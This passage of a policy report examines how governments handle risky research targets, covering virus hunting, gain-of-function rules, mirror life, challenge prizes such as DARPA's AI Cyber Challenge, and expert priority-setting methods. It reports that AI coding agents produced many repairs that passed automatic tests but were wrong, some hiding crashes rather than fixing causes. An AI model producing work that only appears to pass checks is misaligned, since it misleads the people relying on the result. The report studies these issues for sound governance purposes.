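Its critics worried mainly that a researcher might catch a virus in a cave or laboratory and start the pandemic the programme was meant to prevent, and that a public list of the most dangerous viruses would help anyone who wanted to make a weapon. U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation's newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?* reports that White House officials feared foreign actors could use the data to make weapons.

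U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that opposes such research. It quotes Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, who thinks virus hunting has no civilian benefits. That is probably too strong, since a larger collection of related viruses could help scientists design vaccines that work against a whole virus family. But the benefits were hard to demonstrate. An earlier USAID programme, PREDICT, had spent about ten years looking for animal viruses and did not warn the world about COVID-19.

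The first serious objections came from inside the government. The BMJ later revealed that in December 2021, two months after the launch, White House biosecurity officials Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend privately advised USAID's head, Samantha Power, to shut the programme down. Power ordered a review instead. Senator Risch, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, held up the funding because he thought an aid agency could not keep dangerous viruses secure.

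After these delays, USAID had allocated only about 10% of the money and had not approved any field work when it began to close the programme in July 2023, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. The decision to close it first appeared in a single sentence of a Senate spending document, BMJ Group (2023) reported that September.

USAID explained the decision by saying that looking for unknown viruses before they infect people was not a priority. It did not publicly give the danger as a reason. The warnings probably influenced the decision, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials accepted the argument about pandemics or just wanted to end a dispute with Congress.

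It is also unclear how much was lost by stopping. About $12.5 million had been set aside, and some of the planned training would have been useful even to countries that never sampled bats. In *Funding for Key Public Health Surveillance Programs Must Continue* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Myers counts DEEP VZN among several surveillance programmes that lost funding, though he calls it the most controversial. USAID could perhaps have kept the training and dropped the search for new viruses.

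### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

The longest dispute is over gain-of-function research, in which scientists change a pathogen so that it can do something new, such as spread more easily. They usually do this to learn which natural mutations health officials should worry about.

In 2011, two laboratories tried to publish studies of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. The researchers had made versions that spread more easily between mammals. *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* reports that a government advisory board asked them to delay publication because it feared the list of mutations would help someone make a weapon. In early 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months.

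By then the viruses already existed, and two teams knew how to make them. The board could only argue about how much detail to publish, and both papers came out later that year.

On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop such experiments voluntarily. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) attributes the decision to a series of safety incidents at government laboratories. In one, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax.

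The incidents were evidence that good laboratories make mistakes, but none involved a virus that scientists had deliberately made more contagious. They strengthened an argument critics had been making since 2011 and gave officials a reason to act on it.

The pause soon affected useful work. Ordinary mice do not become ill with MERS, so researchers were adapting the virus to mice in order to test treatments. Matthew Frieman, who studied MERS at the University of Maryland, called it "potentially the worst time" for a pause because people were still catching the disease. KBIA (2014) reported that another researcher had been told to stop projects that included monitoring flu viruses already circulating.

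Agencies could exempt work from the moratorium if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the word "urgently" made this a demanding test. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that 10 of the 21 affected projects eventually received exceptions. If almost half of the halted projects deserved to continue, the original category was probably too broad.

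The health department ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. The new framework covered pathogens that scientists had made more contagious or more harmful and that were likely to spread widely and cause severe disease. It excluded natural viruses, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains, so a programme like DEEP VZN could collect dangerous viruses without this review.

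In May 2024, the Biden administration announced a policy that covered more pathogens, including threats to crops and animals, and applied to all federal funding. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order suspended federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than 14 months.

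In the meantime, NIH had to decide which of its projects the order covered. Its infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, and its experts then removed those they considered safe. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, put the removed projects back on the list. According to OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said this was because the experts had been asked only for a list and had no authority to shorten it.

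NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025). Memoli also told the White House about 172 others that NIH might suspend. The group says most of the tuberculosis projects used standard methods to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics or hides from the immune system. The bacterium already does both, and it kills more than a million people a year. Treatment Action Group campaigns for tuberculosis research, so it has an interest in the funding, but its description of the projects is plausible.

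Some critics of gain-of-function research were unhappy too. In September 2025, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. If so, the halt was too broad but still missed some of the research it should have covered.

**What is in force now.** The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bars federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of any of these results, if the result could seriously harm society:

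- making a pathogen or toxin more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated one.

If a project might have one of these results, an independent board must review it and confirm that the ban does not cover it before an agency can fund it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also bars funding for life-science research in "countries of concern".

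The ban leaves officials some discretion. Its text opens by describing research that nobody should do "in any circumstance", but a footnote tells officials to weigh the benefits of work that contributes to medicines and vaccines. Lipsitch thinks officials could interpret the wording in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, and would prefer investment in safer laboratories and training.

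The policy exempts purely computational work unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A team could therefore use federal money to design a new virus with AI, and the ban would apply only once the team proposed to make the virus. For now, the policy hardly affects the models and data that a target like the Genesis Mission's target on living systems would produce. The White House will set up a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

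The policy is also not fully working yet. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the agency issues its own requirements. Funding agencies had until 17 November to publish guidance, but NIH does not appear to have done so by early December. Some tuberculosis researchers have probably been waiting almost a year and a half.

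### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in either of two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

Nobody has made mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), from the think tank RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to make it in 10 to 30 years.

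In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply in the body without setting off the usual defences. It might also spread through soil and water, because the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life themselves, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up trying to build a mirror cell after studying the risks.

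This evidence came from theory and from experiments on individual molecules, since there was no organism to test. The scientists concluded that some mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, even though most of the food around them would have the wrong shape. They could be wrong, and a mirror bacterium might starve, but testing this directly would mean building the organism they were worried about.

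The response to the warning about mirror organisms has been unusually quick. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025, and the US National Academies began a review. The US policy of July 2026 then barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, about 19 months after the warning. By comparison, the US government took almost three years to pause funding after the bird flu experiments.

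The American ban has gaps. It appears in a footnote as an example of making a "biological agent" more harmful, an odd description of an organism that does not exist yet. It does not cover research without federal funding, although the government wants institutions to follow similar rules, and it does not apply in other countries. Officials also did not define how close federally funded scientists may come to making a mirror organism.

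Scientists who agree that mirror life is dangerous disagree about whether to restrict the research that leads towards it. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" creating mirror life is a bad idea. But mirror-image molecules could make good medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could produce such molecules cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Banning the organism would sacrifice almost nothing today, but extending the ban to the ribosome might prevent the development of some useful drugs.

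### What early objections achieved

Early objections prevented results that nobody could have undone later. USAID closed DEEP VZN before the program had collected any viruses, and scientists abandoned the mirror cell before anyone knew how to make it. By the time a board reviewed the bird flu papers, the viruses already existed and the researchers knew how to make them. Opponents of the Colorado gas tests could prevent further explosions, but they could not clean up after the ones that had already happened.

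Early objections also meet less resistance. No company sells mirror bacteria, and no university department depends on them for funding. But by 2014, flu researchers had staff, students and grants to protect, and some were doing work that patients needed.

The disadvantage of acting early is that the evidence is weaker. Nobody will ever know whether DEEP VZN would have caused a pandemic, helped to prevent one, or found only harmless bat viruses. A government that acts on forecasts of harm will sometimes stop good research and never find out. This is easier to accept when the research offers little benefit, as with mirror bacteria, than when it might lead to a vaccine.

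In three of the cases, some of the most effective objectors were insiders: biologists paid by the commission, White House officials, and scientists who had hoped to build a mirror cell. They understood the work and had access to the people in charge. But Viereck and Pruitt lost their jobs for objecting, and the advice to close DEEP VZN stayed private until a journalist uncovered it. Others in their position may have kept quiet, and governments may have dropped some dangerous targets without any public record.

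The 2014 and 2025 halts, which covered whole categories of experiment, caused the greatest loss of useful work. Administrators stopped the research first and separated the dangerous projects from the useful ones afterwards. Cancelling a single project, such as Chariot or DEEP VZN, did not interrupt unrelated research such as work on tuberculosis.

A narrow decision has the opposite weakness, because a government can cancel one project and keep pursuing the same target. The Atomic Energy Commission gave up its plan for a harbour in 1962 but still wanted peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. It later exploded five bombs under New Mexico and Colorado to extract natural gas.

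## What do challenge prizes show about setting a target and its safety rules?

A target is easiest to make safer before work on it begins. A challenge prize is a good opportunity to do this, because the organiser has to write detailed rules in advance and entrants follow them closely to win. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to find and repair software flaws, suggests that such rules can push entrants towards defensive work. But organisers have little control over what entrants, especially the losing ones, do after the contest.

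### How the rules steer entrants

*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes prizes with a fixed deadline from those with a fixed objective. With a fixed deadline, the best entry on the day wins, so the goal can be fairly vague, but every entry may be poor. With a fixed objective, the contest stays open until somebody succeeds, so the organiser has to define success exactly.

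The organiser of a challenge prize does not supervise the work, and entrants concentrate on whatever earns the reward. If a prize for new antibiotics measured only how well a compound kills bacteria, it would give entrants no reason to check whether the compound damages the kidneys.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had this problem in an earlier contest, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. Automated systems attacked their rivals' software while defending their own, and they lost points if a repair slowed a program down or took it offline. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that one competitor later simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that it would have come third.

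### Do prizes cause innovation?

The effect of prizes on innovation is hard to establish, because organisers often offer them in fields that are already advancing. The best evidence comes from English farm machinery. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the Royal Agricultural Society's annual competitions from 1839 to 1939, which attracted 15,032 entries and made 1,986 awards. They matched the prizes to British patents, and also counted the patents whose owners paid to renew them, which were probably more valuable.

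From 1856 to 1872, the society rotated its prizes on a three-year cycle between machines for preparing the soil, growing and harvesting crops, and processing crops and animal feed. Inventions were unlikely to follow the same cycle by chance, so a rise in patents for a type of machine in its prize year is good evidence that the prize caused the rise.

Patents did rise, and the effects were even larger in the rotation years. Medals mattered more than money. A medal was excellent advertising, while the average cash prize covered only about a third of the price of one machine. Inventors did not seem to abandon other kinds of machine to pursue the prizes. Even inventors who never entered patented more in the chosen categories, perhaps because they learned from the prizes which problems mattered. A government that names a target may therefore influence many people it does not fund.

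Other evidence is thin. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reviewed the literature and found no other study showing that prizes of this kind cause more patents. It also cites Sigurdson (2021), who found that prizes increased collaboration and influenced the direction of research.

The economic historian Zorina Khan is more sceptical. In *Prestige and Profit*, she examined several thousand prizes from another English body, the Royal Society of Arts, and found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually skipped the prizes and took out patents. But the Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent, while the agricultural society let them have both.

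*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, by Graff Zivin and Lyons, describes a contest inside a large life-sciences company. Entrants produced more novel ideas when one winner took all the money than when the ten best entries shared it. A single large prize may therefore suit a software contest, but it also gives entrants more reason to take risks, which would be worrying if they worked with dangerous microbes.

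### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million in prizes. Teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in the free, publicly available software that hospitals, power companies and many others rely on. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real programs.

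The scoring favoured repair. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists four ways to earn points:

| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists, usually by crashing the program | 2 |
| A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 6 |
| A correct verdict on somebody else's report of a flaw | 1 |
| A correct link between a proof, a repair and a report | 7 |

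A system that only proved that a flaw existed could earn 2 points. If it also repaired the flaw and linked the proof to the repair, it could earn 12 (2 for the proof, 6 for the repair and 4 for the link). Points for proofs, repairs and verdicts fell over time, reaching half their initial value by the deadline. A system lost as many points for a wrong link as it earned for a correct one.

DARPA also penalised careless guessing. It multiplied each team's score on a task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A team that was right half the time lost about 6% of its points, and a team that was right a quarter of the time lost about 32%. The penalty affected the result. Theori, a security company, lost about 16 points to it and finished third, less than 9 points behind the runner-up.

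Together, the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, but Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and reported that the systems had repaired 12 of them.

The ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best methods. Zhang and colleagues think a system using fairly basic techniques could have reached the top three if it had kept running. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have crashed two of the leading systems.

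DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task, counting any of the four kinds of submission as a task. This excludes the prizes and two years of development, and it may cover only spending on language models. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending in the final as $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,400 successes, which is more than seven teams could have scored on 63 flaws. The $82,000 would pay for about 540, which is more plausible.

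### Did rewarding repair keep the work defensive?

It did to some extent. Unlike the 2016 contest, this one gave no points for attacking anyone, and teams put a lot of work into repair. The winner, Team Atlanta, built eight different repair agents.

But DARPA rewarded repair without requiring it, so a system could still score by finding flaws and leaving them unfixed. Requiring repair would not have prevented misuse either, because a system has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can keep the part that finds flaws and remove the part that fixes them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt these systems to produce attacks automatically.

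A good repair is also hard to define. DARPA banned fake repairs, such as fixing a fault in how a program frees memory by stopping it from ever freeing memory, but subtler mistakes can get past automatic tests. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two AI coding agents, the agents produced 53 and 57 repairs that passed every automatic test, but experts judged 38% and 46% of them wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause. The two top-scoring teams did better, with 16% and 21% of their repairs wrong. Entrants could likewise pass an automatic check of a safety rule without meeting the rule's purpose.

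DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems, which made them available to both defenders and attackers. The known results since then are mostly defensive. DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to repair important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects and earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to use the tools. Theori, which now sells its system, had signed up fewer than five such operators.

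Attackers do not announce their successes, so no one can tell from these figures whether publication made the public safer overall. It probably did, because the people who secure free software often have little money and the tools are cheap to run. Publication also gives attackers less extra help as general AI models learn to find flaws without these tools.

### The Longitude Prize

In 2014, a British committee led by the astronomer Martin Rees listed six problems, and the public voted to make antibiotic resistance the subject of a large prize. The other five were dementia, paralysis, clean water, food and low-carbon flight.

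The organisers then had to turn this broad subject into something they could test. According to Nesta, the innovation foundation that funded the prize, they asked for a device that could show within minutes whether an infection is bacterial and, if so, which antibiotic to prescribe. Doctors could then stop prescribing antibiotics that would not work.

The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Rapid UTI test wins £8m Longitude Prize on Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that more than 250 teams entered. Sysmex Astrego, a Swedish company, won the £8 million in June 2024, ten years after the vote. Its device tests a urine sample, detects a bacterial infection in 15 minutes and identifies a suitable antibiotic within 45. Patients normally wait two or three days for results, according to Challenge Works' *From 3 days to 45 minutes* (2024). The winning test is for urinary infections, so it solves a much smaller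 problem than the one the public chose.

The prize seems to have changed what the winners worked on. Johan Elf, the company's founder, told Pathology in Practice that his group had been developing its technology only for basic science until it heard about the prize. He had just won, so he had reason to give the prize generous credit, but the team did enter in 2015, two years before the company existed. Nobody knows whether another team would have built a similar test without the prize.

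The vote gave the public a say, but only among options the committee had already chosen. A safety check would work best while the committee is choosing, because specialists could then remove a dangerous problem before the public became attached to it. None of the six options needed removing. A rapid test for infections is a protective target, and the devices that hundreds of losing teams were left with would be of little use to an attacker.

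### A contest without a large reward

CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, suggests that a good test can matter more than a large reward. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not published, so teams cannot look up the answers. Teams predict each shape from the protein's chemical sequence, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

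CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. The company had many other reasons to work on proteins, so CASP was only part of the reason for this success, but it let everyone see which methods worked.

CASP's organisers have little power over what entrants do with their systems after the contest, because they have no large prize to withhold. DeepMind itself decided to publish AlphaFold 2's code in 2021. It also decided to announce AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without the code, then released the code to academic researchers six months later.

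### Which safety rules can a prize enforce?

Organisers can restrict who enters a contest and what they build. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required each team to name its sponsors and include at least one American citizen or permanent resident. People under US sanctions could not lead a team, and teams needed written permission to build a system for any purpose other than finding and repairing flaws. Such rules keep some obvious risks out of the contest, but anyone can work on a published target without entering.

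Organisers can also withhold a prize. In 1877, the agricultural society withheld its gold medal for a machine that binds sheaves of corn because none of the entries was good enough, and it awarded the medal to an improved machine a year later. A modern organiser could do the same if every entry failed a safety test. This would work better than deducting a few points, since an excellent but dangerous entry might still win despite the deduction.

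Disclosure rules work well when the organiser sees the results first. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems sent their findings to DARPA's server. According to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, specialists checked the real flaws and reported them privately to the software's maintainers. The details of a flaw stay secret until it is fixed or, usually, until 90 days have passed.

Limits on publication are harder to enforce. An organiser can make secrecy a condition of the prize, as DARPA did with openness, but the condition matters most to teams that expect to win. DARPA's publication rule did not apply to the 35 teams that failed to reach the final, so they could keep their work private. Small businesses that won $1 million each early in the competition did not have to publish either, unless they reached the semifinal's top seven.

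This did little harm in a contest about repairing software. But suppose a government offered a prize for the best AI model of how viruses escape the immune system, and 42 teams entered. Even if the government restricted access to the winning model, the other 41 would still exist, and some would be nearly as good.

A government could make every entrant sign a promise to protect or delete its model. A court might enforce the promise, but the government would first have to discover a breach, and copying a file leaves little trace. A safer approach would be to keep the dangerous data on government computers and let teams submit programs that train models there. Losing teams would then leave without the data or the trained models, though they would still know which methods had worked.

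Prizes are therefore best for targets where even the losing entries are fairly harmless. For more dangerous work, a grant gives the government more control, because it knows whom it is paying, can inspect the work and can stop funding it partway through.

The Genesis Mission has relied on grants and similar awards so far. The White House order allows agencies to hold prize competitions, but no agency appears to have launched one under the order by early December 2026. If the Department of Energy keeps using grants, it could attach safety conditions to every award, including those for projects that fail.

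## Can formal priority-setting exercises weigh danger against benefit?

Formal priority-setting exercises can weigh danger against benefit, but organisers rarely ask experts about danger, and the usual way of combining scores lets large benefits cancel out a serious risk. A minimum safety score would fix the second problem, but it would still depend on experts' guesses about rare disasters, and there is little evidence that those guesses are accurate.

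### Scoring research ideas in global health

The CHNRI method takes its name from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, which developed it in 2005 and 2006. Researchers have since used it in more than 200 published studies, according to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*. Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, describes how it works:

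1. The organisers define the context, such as which diseases and countries matter and how soon they want results, and choose the criteria.
2. Dozens of experts propose research ideas. The organisers merge similar ones, which usually leaves 100 to 200.
3. The experts, working separately, say whether each idea is likely to meet each criterion. "Yes" counts as 1, "no" as 0 and "undecided" as 0.5. Experts who know too little leave the box blank.
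4. The organisers average the answers.

The standard criteria are whether research can answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would make health fairer. The formulas are:

- Criterion score (C) = 100 × sum of the experts' answers ÷ number of answers
- Priority score = (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + w₅C₅) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅)

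Here w is the weight of each criterion. Most organisers weight them equally, which makes the priority score a simple average.

Suppose 40 experts judge whether clinics could afford a new pneumonia test. If 30 say yes, 4 are undecided and 6 say no, the test scores 80 for affordability. The score shows that most of the experts are optimistic, but it doesn't estimate how many clinics would buy the test.

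### Ranking telescopes and spacecraft

American space scientists agree on a plan for each of their fields about every ten years. A section of federal law, *National Academies decadal surveys*, requires NASA to commission these plans and, whenever possible, to include independent estimates of cost and technical readiness.

A committee and its specialist panels collect proposals from scientists and weigh the scientific value of each against a rough cost. They send the most promising to the Aerospace Corporation, an outside contractor. Its engineers compare each proposal with existing spacecraft, rate its technical risk as low, medium or high, and estimate a cost that the mission has a 70% chance of staying within. The committee then ranks the missions.

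The outside check exists because scientists underestimate the cost of their own ideas. The National Academies' *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015) reports that costs across 20 missions grew by 56% between early design and launch. The estimated cost of LISA, a proposed gravitational-wave observatory, rose from $250 million in the 2001 astronomy survey to $2.4 billion in the 2010 survey, according to SpaceNews.

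In the 2011 planetary survey, the committee ranked the science of a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa very highly but judged the mission unaffordable as proposed. In effect, the committee treated cost as a threshold that excellent science could not offset.

### Delphi rounds and horizon scans

In a Delphi exercise, experts answer a questionnaire, usually anonymously, then see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again. A horizon scan is a search for emerging developments that few people have noticed. Participants typically propose issues, score them, discuss the leading ones and score them again.

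Rudan led the development of CHNRI and prefers it to Delphi. He objects in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (2016) that the managers of a Delphi exercise, or participants with strong opinions, can sway everybody else. The objection is stronger for exercises with open discussion than for anonymous ones.

Other evidence favors Delphi. In 1999, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi groups with a simple average of independent answers. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. But many of the questions were about facts or the near future, which are much easier to check than the long-term effects of research.

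A second round does not always change the results much. *Prioritising measures and interventions to strengthen research reproducibility* describes a Delphi exercise on 41 ways to measure or improve the reliability of research. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), agreement rose from 0.26 to 0.40 between rounds, but no new items reached the priority list.

Horizon scans have a reasonable record of spotting issues that later matter. In 2019, William Sutherland and colleagues looked back at 15 issues that their conservation scan had picked ten years earlier. Five, including microplastic pollution, had become widely important, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. They were assessing their own work, however, and their count leaves out important issues that the scan missed.

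### How stable are the rankings?

CHNRI rankings are fairly stable once enough experts take part. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, used 91 experts' scores for 205 ideas about newborn health. They repeatedly drew random groups from the 91 and compared each group's top 20 ideas with the top 20 from all 91. Chance alone would produce about two matches. Groups of 55 typically matched on 15 ideas, and larger groups did little better.

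Stable rankings can still be wrong, because 91 experts may share the same mistake. An organiser could also move a score by 20 points by inviting different experts. Those in poorer countries gave typical scores of 72 for fairness and 54 for disease prevention, while those in rich countries gave 48 and 32.

### Do funders follow them?

NASA mostly follows the recommendations of scientists' priority-setting surveys. SpaceNews reports that a review of the 2011 planetary survey found the agency had made good progress on the survey's recommendations despite budget cuts. Astronomers take part partly out of self-interest. John Bahcall, who chaired the astronomy survey for the 1990s, explains in *Prioritizing Science* that if astronomers did not set priorities, officials would set them less well.

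But a high rank does not guarantee that a mission will go ahead. Mars Sample Return was among the top priorities of the last two planetary surveys. Its cost rose to as much as $11 billion, and in January 2026 congressional negotiators withdrew support for the existing programme, according to Payload's *House minibus bill would kill Mars Sample Return*.

Health funders are less closely tied to the rankings. When the World Health Organization showed 50 top CHNRI priorities to funders in 2009, the funders' views often differed from the researchers'. *Setting Global Research Priorities in Pediatric and Adolescent HIV* cites a team that counted the publications that followed an earlier exercise but could not tell whether the exercise had caused them.

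The most detailed check concerns childhood cancer in Britain, where patients, families and professionals had agreed on 23 priorities. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, matched these to 452 research grants worth £113 million. Projects on better and kinder treatments, the first priority, received £94 million. Five priorities received nothing, including a better experience in hospital, which was the children's first choice. Some of the grants were older than the list, so their funders could not have followed it. Even so, most of the money went to laboratory research that funders would probably have supported anyway.

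### Do organisers ask about harm?

Formal priority-setting exercises seldom include the harm that the research itself could cause. Rudan lists 20 possible criteria for CHNRI exercises, including public opinion, patents and the chance of publishing in a famous journal. None mentions accidents or misuse. The closest is "ethical aspects", which could cover misuse but could equally mean patients' consent. Users can add criteria for safety, so they leave it out by habit rather than because the method requires it.

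The omission matters more when the subject is dangerous. In *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, Song, Adeloye and colleagues (2024) had 42 experts score 163 ideas on feasibility, reducing the impact of a pandemic, changing how people approach the problem, practical use and fairness. Under these criteria, a project to make bat viruses more contagious could score well if experts thought it would lead to vaccines. The top-ranked idea, finding ways to make more vaccines and medicines in poorer countries, was fairly harmless. But none of the top 20 ideas was about preventing laboratory accidents or the misuse of research.

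Other exercises rank pathogens by how dangerous they are, so that researchers can prepare for the worst ones. A high rank can also lead more laboratories to work with a pathogen, which increases the chance of an accident. *Scoping review on the prioritisation of high-consequence infectious pathogens* found that none of the exercises it examined had described its methods clearly enough for others to repeat or publicly reported monitoring its impact.

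Technical risk in the decadal surveys means the risk that a spacecraft will be late, too heavy or too expensive. Mars Sample Return also carried a small risk of bringing back living microbes, but NASA treated that as a containment problem, separate from the mission's scientific rank.

Horizon scans are better at including harm, because participants can propose threats as well as opportunities. In a 2020 scan of bioengineering, 38 participants chose 20 issues, including crops for changing climates and malicious uses of chemicals that affect the brain. But listing threats and opportunities together does not weigh them against each other.

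### Why an average hides danger

Adding safety as a criterion may not be enough. Suppose officials score two targets out of 100 on four equally weighted criteria. Target A is an AI model that predicts how viruses could escape vaccines, and target B is one that spots outbreaks in hospital records. The scores are invented.

| Criterion | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 90 | 60 |
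| Health benefit | 80 | 60 |
| Fit with national needs | 85 | 65 |
| Safety | 10 | 75 |
| **Average** | **66.25** | **65** |

Target A ranks first, although the experts think it is very unsafe, because the average lets extra feasibility and benefit make up for 65 lost points of safety. That trade-off is reasonable for cost or speed, but being feasible doesn't make a project safer. It may even make the project more dangerous, because the harmful result is more likely to happen.

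If officials require a safety score of at least 40, they exclude A and choose B. CHNRI organisers could do the same by adding safety to their criteria and removing any idea that scores too low on it before ranking the rest.

Averaging experts' scores can also hide warnings from those best qualified to judge a danger. If 38 of 42 experts think a project is safe and four do not, it scores about 90 out of 100 for safety, but those four may be the only virologists in the group. Organisers should look at the reasons behind the low scores before averaging them.

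### Weights, thresholds and expected losses

Officials could instead give safety more weight. In the example, B overtakes A if safety's share of the total rises from 25% to slightly more than 26%. A ranking that depends on such a small change is not a good basis for a decision about viruses. A worse target, with a safety score of 0 and perfect scores for everything else, would still beat B until safety counted for about 34%. Very large weights would let trivial differences in safety decide between two harmless projects.

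A threshold prevents this trade, but a small error in a score near the threshold can change the decision. In the pandemic exercise, one idea scored 55 for practical use, with a 95% confidence interval from 39 to 70. If a safety score were equally uncertain, nobody could be sure whether it belonged above or below 40. People who want a project to go ahead would also have a reason to score it just above 40. And a strict threshold ignores benefits, so it could exclude research on a disease that already kills a million people a year.

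Officials can compare an expected-loss estimate directly with a target's expected benefit. They calculate the expected loss by multiplying the chance of a disaster by the damage it would do. Suppose a target would save 2,000 lives a year but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, which is less than the benefit. If the chance is really 1 in 2,000, the expected loss is 5,000 lives a year, which is more than the benefit.

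Nobody can use experience to tell those two probabilities apart. Engineers can correct an optimistic budget because they have records of many earlier spacecraft, but there is no similar record of engineered pandemics. An estimate is still useful if officials show which assumptions change it and publish a range instead of a single number, which would look more precise than it is.

Thresholds seem the best of the three for severe harms, provided specialists review borderline cases. Weights and averages are good enough for choosing among the remaining targets.

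### Experts' priorities for AI safety research

Some exercises rank research that is meant to reduce danger. The largest on AI is by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, who listed 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. Each rated areas they knew on two scales from 1 to 5:

- Importance: whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in economic harm.
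- Tractability: whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

The survey's "promise" score is the average importance multiplied by the average tractability. These areas came top, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
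| Testing whether AI could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
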